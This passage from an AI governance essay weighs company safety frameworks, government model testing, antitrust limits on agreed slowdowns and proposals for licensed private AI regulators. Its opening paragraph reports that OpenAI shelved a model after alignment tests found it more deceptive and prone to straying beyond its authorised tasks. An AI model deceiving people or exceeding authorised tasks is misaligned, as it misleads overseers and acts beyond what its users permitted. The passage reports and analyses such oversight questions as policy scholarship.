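OpenAI gave the companies' case some support when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

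Withholding a finished model costs money, so OpenAI's decision to do so is better evidence of good faith than a written policy. But that evidence depends on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed, and it could have decided otherwise without breaking any outside body's rule.

The best example of outside checking is a UK government test of two OpenAI models' hacking ability. OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical". *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December, reported that both models had broken into the Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The Institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating. Its testers had turned off the models' safeguards,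 the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but not of how often customers could misuse them.

The Institute checked the capability threshold but not the decision to release, and it published its report after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. It could not have stopped the release anyway, because companies give it access voluntarily (Rost 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*).

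Anthropic's judgement on biology had much less outside support. In November it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, although it had treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold for known ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. He assessed Anthropic's published evidence and ran no tests of his own, so the judgement still rests mainly on the company's word.

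The difference matters because, as Rost notes, tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Once government testers have watched a model break into a network, the company can hardly deny that the model can do so. A finding that a model *cannot* help design a new pathogen depends on how hard the testers tried, and the company benefits from that finding because it can keep its safeguards lighter. Outside checking is therefore most valuable when a company reports that its model is below the line.

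Another of Anthropic's November decisions shows how much depends on who interprets a threshold. The company's policy counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if progress doubles and automation is plausibly a major cause. For example, if models would normally become nine times as capable in a year, measured by computing power and better methods combined, doubled progress would make them 81 times as capable. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document issued the day before had said Mythos 5.2 did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain".

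Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because one concerns the company's overall progress and the other a single model. The distinction matters because Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses this threshold and its public version omits important information. Read literally, this rule lets the company say that it has met the threshold without needing a review, because none of its models has crossed it. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or trustees decide whether the omissions are important. The trust can also request a review on its own initiative.

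On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, as CNN reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Few regulators could have acted so fast. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic was willing and nobody required it to pause, so it can end the pause as freely as it began it.

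### Why rivals cannot simply agree on a limit

Agreeing on a common limit is the obvious solution if each company's limit depends on what the others do, but competition law makes this risky. American law forbids agreements between rivals that restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back products is one of the clearest examples, because customers get less choice and may pay more.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law rests on the assumption that competition benefits the public, and only Congress can make an exception. Companies are not automatically protected when they set standards, either. In *Allied Tube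 & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. They won by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court refused to exempt them from liability.

Companies can more safely share information about a jailbreak or develop a common test, since neither stops anyone from selling a model. An agreement not to release models above a certain score would be much harder to defend. This may be one reason the Forum publishes definitions and methods and leaves the limits to its members.

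On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and several executives can call for a slowdown without one. But the suit gives companies a reason to be careful about conditional promises. Anthropic's policy is to delay its own most capable models if all its leading competitors can make a strong case that theirs are safe, until it can match that case. Anthropic made this promise on its own, but a hostile lawyer could present it as an invitation to the others.

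Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing tests and warnings. A public exemption would be better for a common limit on releases, because the authority granting it could make its approval of the limit a condition. Without that condition, an exemption would let six companies choose the public's level of risk together instead of separately.

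### A rubric for legitimacy and accountability

Rost's April 2026 paper applies the same questions to several ways of governing AI, and rates each answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing.

| Question | Company commitments | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: could those affected reasonably accept the public reasons? | Failing | Strained | Strained |
| Accountability: can an independent body get information, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
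| Corrigibility: can outsiders correct or stop the AI system? | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Non-domination: can affected people contest decisions? | Failing | Strained | Strained |
| Subsidiarity: do decisions happen at the right level? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: does the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, made these ratings alone and asks for independent raters to test them. Rost judged Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which predates the company's regular risk reports and rules for outside review.

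The legitimacy rating should stay at failing. Rost gives that rating where private actors exercise something like public power without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. Anthropic now promises to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, which is an improvement in reasoning. But nobody exposed to the risks has authorised the company to make that judgement for them.

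Accountability is a closer call. Rost wrote that companies' self-reports were the only mechanism, which understates the value of the UK Institute's tests. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports may publish their disagreements, but they cannot delay a release. About once a year, the company also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, includes a review of part of the risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model, which hardly counts as independent. On their own, these arrangements fail because no outsider can impose a consequence. Including the EU AI Office, which can question and fine signatories of the code, raises the rating to strained.

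### Verdict on the companies and the Forum

Company frameworks have the weakest input legitimacy of the cases so far. Companies choose both the capability threshold and the tolerable level of risk, and they profit from the releases those choices permit. Anthropic's trust gives people other than shareholders a check on the company, but the public does not choose the trustees. The Forum gives outsiders no vote. Even ACGIH's committee, which guaranteed workers no vote, included members from outside the companies that sold the chemicals.

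Throughput legitimacy is mixed and varies between companies. Anthropic publishes its thresholds and its changes to them, with at least brief reasons, and OpenAI let government testers publish findings about its most dangerous models. The Forum openly describes the weaknesses in its members' methods. The main fault is that the executives responsible for a company's commercial success also decide whether a model is safe enough, and outside review usually happens at the company's invitation.

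Output legitimacy is moderate for work that outsiders can observe. Companies have built safeguards, shared warnings and held back models at some cost. But their knowledge did not prevent the accidents during testing in 2026, and the Forum does not list xAI or any Chinese developer as a member. No record yet shows whether the companies' limits keep the risk of catastrophe low.

Anthropic's policy says that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, so it does not present company frameworks as the final answer.

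## Proposals for government-licensed private AI regulators

Anthropic holds that third parties should judge whether developers are safe enough, but this leaves open who those third parties would be, who would pay them and whom they would answer to. Several American proposals would give the job to government-licensed private regulators. The aim is to combine a private body's technical skill with an elected government's authority.

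### A market in regulation

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives a detailed version of the idea, which the two first circulated in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. They argue that governments now lack the skill to turn broad aims for AI into technical requirements, so they leave the details to industry bodies, which make value choices that voters cannot reverse. They think that making the EU's AI standards committee more open and balanced, as many of its critics want, would not be enough, because private actors who do not answer to the public would still be making the choices.

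In their model, the government sets the outcome that regulation must achieve. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. Private regulators then compete to sell developers a way of achieving it. For biological weapons, the steps would be:

1. The government sets a date by which every developer of frontier models must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
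2. The government states the outcome. At first this would be a principle, that the company's testing "warrants high confidence" that a model does not help non-state groups make certain toxins.
3. A group of experts at the licensing agency decides what "high confidence" means and which testing companies achieve it.
4. Each licensed company chooses its own methods, such as attacking the model to find weaknesses or monitoring it with software.
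5. Each developer picks a testing company, pays it and may later switch to another.
6. The agency checks the results and can suspend, restrict or revoke a licence.

In theory, private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because a regulator that missed the government's target would lose its licence.

### Legal protection for companies that volunteer

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows from this approach but makes it voluntary. A developer could ask a licensed private body to certify that it meets the body's published safety standards, with an audit every year. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer.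 The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or a model that escaped from the developer's own systems.

Ball compares AI with the telephone network, whose owners do not pay for fraud committed by phone. He also fears that, through lawsuits, judges and juries with no technical training would write the first AI safety standards.

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license the private bodies, renew their licences periodically, investigate them for negligence and revoke licences. It would review applicants mainly for technical competence and independence from industry. To prevent political interference, the commission would have no broad power to make rules. The private bodies would decide what their standards required and how to test for it. Ball suggests that lawmakers could later set targets, such as a maximum number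 of incidents, once they had data on real harms.

### What happened to the bills

California's Senate Bill 813 at first closely resembled Ball's proposal. Its sponsor, Fathom, promotes licensed verification of AI, and Ball was a fellow there. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records that Fathom considered itself one of the few organisations likely to qualify for a licence. Under the bill, the state's Attorney General would approve private bodies whose plans ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", but could not modify those plans. Certification would protect a product's developer and users from most injury claims.

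According to the committee's analysis, this protection would discourage care. In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer without proving intentional misconduct.

The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators first reduced the protection to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which victims could rebut, and then removed the presumption too. By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission to set safety standards, with members representing workers and civil society, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not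 have the expertise to cover every use of AI. In August legislators dropped the commission as well.

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit as evidence but does not have to treat it as decisive. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California's rules would diverge from national and international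 standards.

California therefore kept the licence but neither Hadfield and Clark's compulsory contract nor Ball's legal protection, which were meant to give developers a reason to use a licensed verifier. A developer might still want a verifier's approval to reassure customers or impress a jury.

Other states have also moved cautiously. Virginia's bill originally created a state licence for verifiers, but the version signed in April 2026 only required a legislative commission to study the idea, according to Fathom (2026). Connecticut approved a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). The audit firm BABL AI reports that the pilot begins in July 2027. California's scheme was not operating in 2026 either.

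Two other measures would make outside checks compulsory. Illinois enacted a law in 2026 that requires the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law, including by following their own safety frameworks. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, comes closer to Hadfield and Clark's model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would require large developers to use a federally licensed verifier, which would also assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate.

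### Who would choose the tolerable level of risk

All these schemes involve a public authority, but this gives the public a say in how much risk to accept only if the authority itself sets that level.

| Design | Who chooses the tolerable-risk level | Input legitimacy of that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark, if legislators set a number | Elected legislators | Strong |
| Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example | Experts at the licensing agency | Fairly weak |
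| Ball | Each private body, through its standards | Weak |
| SB 813 as introduced | Each private body, if the Attorney General finds its plan acceptable | Fairly weak |
| SB 813 as enacted | Each developer, as before | Very weak |

Hadfield and Clark's proposal appears in two rows because their own example weakens their claim that it cures the democratic fault. In that example, elected politicians would choose the aim of preventing biological weapons, which almost nobody disputes, and experts would decide how much confidence is enough. If the experts accept a 1% chance that a dangerous model has passed its tests, they have made the value choice themselves. The experts would resemble the ICRP, except that a government would appoint and could replace them. Legislators could correct this by setting the acceptable chance themselves and leaving the experts to judge whether a regulator's methods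 achieve it.

In Ball's framework, the narrow review that keeps politicians out of technical decisions also keeps them from deciding how much risk is acceptable. If two private bodies were both competent and independent, but one tolerated ten times as much risk as the other, the commission would have no clear ground for refusing either a licence. Ball's suggestion of setting targets later would help with fraud and theft, which happen often enough to count. For catastrophes, the data would have to come from the very events the rule is supposed to prevent.

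The enacted California law does not address the question. Its audits examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which lets large developers write their own frameworks for catastrophic risk. A verifier could truthfully report that a company had followed every rule even if the company accepted a level of risk that most Californians would reject.

A legislature that did set a number would also have to state it as a limit on the total risk to the public. Suppose it accepted a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 that AI would cause a major epidemic, and the licensing agency licensed five regulators. If the agency allowed each regulator's clients to reach 1 in 1,000, the total risk could be about 1 in 200. The agency would have to give each regulator a share of the limit, such as 1 in 5,000, and adjust the shares whenever a developer switched regulators.

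### Does competition improve the results?

Competition between private regulators should work well where the government can measure harm. Suppose self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash 10 times per million miles, and those overseen by another crash 20 times. After ten million miles each, the government would expect about 100 crashes from the first group and 200 from the second, too large a difference to be chance. The second regulator would have to improve or lose its licence. The first could win customers only by achieving the same safety more cheaply, perhaps with better monitoring software. Hadfield and Clark hope for this kind of innovation, and argue convincingly that a government department would have less reason to invest in it.

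Years without a disaster give the agency almost no evidence of whether a limit on rare catastrophes works. A private regulator could therefore cut its prices by testing less, and the agency would see no difference in the results.

The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a type of AI. A regulator with two clients loses half its income when one leaves, compared with about 1% for a regulator with 100 clients. If six large developers shared three regulators, each regulator would find it very hard to fail a client. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share to preserve competition, but in such a small market that would leave every regulator dependent on even fewer clients.

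The small market also weakens their argument that governments could more easily supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies. With so few frontier developers, an agency could supervise them directly with little more effort.

### Paid by the companies they regulate

The main objection to these proposals is that private regulators will compete by being lenient. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. Rival forest labels face similar pressure.

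The credit rating industry offers a warning. Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay, and they can switch to another agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. More competition does not seem to have helped. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

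Hadfield and Clark cite the rating agencies as a failure of oversight. The agencies had no formal government supervision and were largely safe from lawsuits over their mistakes, whereas a licensed AI regulator would have to prove its results. This distinction is fair, so the history of credit rating does not refute their model. But anyone can count defaults, and investors lost money when the ratings were wrong. If those pressures did not keep the agencies strict, a regulator of catastrophic risk, whose mistakes may stay hidden for decades, would need much closer supervision.

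Supporters rely partly on the threat that a lax private body will lose its licence. Under Ball's framework, revoking the licence would end the legal protection of every developer the body had certified, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax bodies. Whether the threat works depends on how likely the government is to discover that a body is lax. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $5 million a year, and losing protection would cost the developer $500 million. If only a disaster would expose the body, and the yearly chance of one is 1 in 1,000, the developer's expected loss is $500,000 a year, far less than it saves. If inspections raise the yearly chance of exposure to 1 in 20, the expected loss is $25 million a year, and the developer is better off with a stricter body.

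The penalty is also hard to use. Ball calls it a "blunt instrument" because it would punish careful developers along with careless ones. A commission might hesitate to remove protection from several of the country's largest companies at once.

Inspecting the regulators' work is therefore more promising than waiting for outcomes. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this, although it concerned pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other staff recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers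 made these changes together, so the main result does not show which mattered most.

An AI agency could copy the method by assigning testers to developers and repeating a sample of their tests. Anthropic has itself proposed government or pooled funding to keep evaluators independent of the developers they assess. California's law forbids payments that depend on an audit's result, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor the next year. Assigning testers would remove the pressure on them to please developers, but it would also end the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark count on for innovation. For catastrophic risks, that loss seems acceptable because customers cannot tell a better regulator from a more lenient one.

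### Judging designs without a record

A licensing scheme could have more input legitimacy than any of the other AI arrangements if elected legislators set the tolerable level of risk. Hadfield and Clark's model allows this but does not ensure it, and Ball's framework leaves the choice to private bodies. California's final law requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It reserves no place for workers or consumers, whom the agency need only consult "as appropriate".

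As written, the proposals appear to have moderately good throughput legitimacy. A regulator that had to defend its methods to a licensing agency would be more accountable than a company judging its own model. California will publish its approval criteria, and verifiers must report their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. But the law does not require verifiers to publish their findings on each company, so the public may never learn which models did badly.

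The output legitimacy of licensed private regulators is unknown. They are most likely to succeed with frequent, measurable harms such as fraud or car crashes, and least likely with catastrophes, unless the agency inspects their testing. Connecticut's pilot may show whether verifiers can find clients and test AI models competently, but because it is voluntary, it will provide little evidence of how they treat a developer that would rather not be tested.
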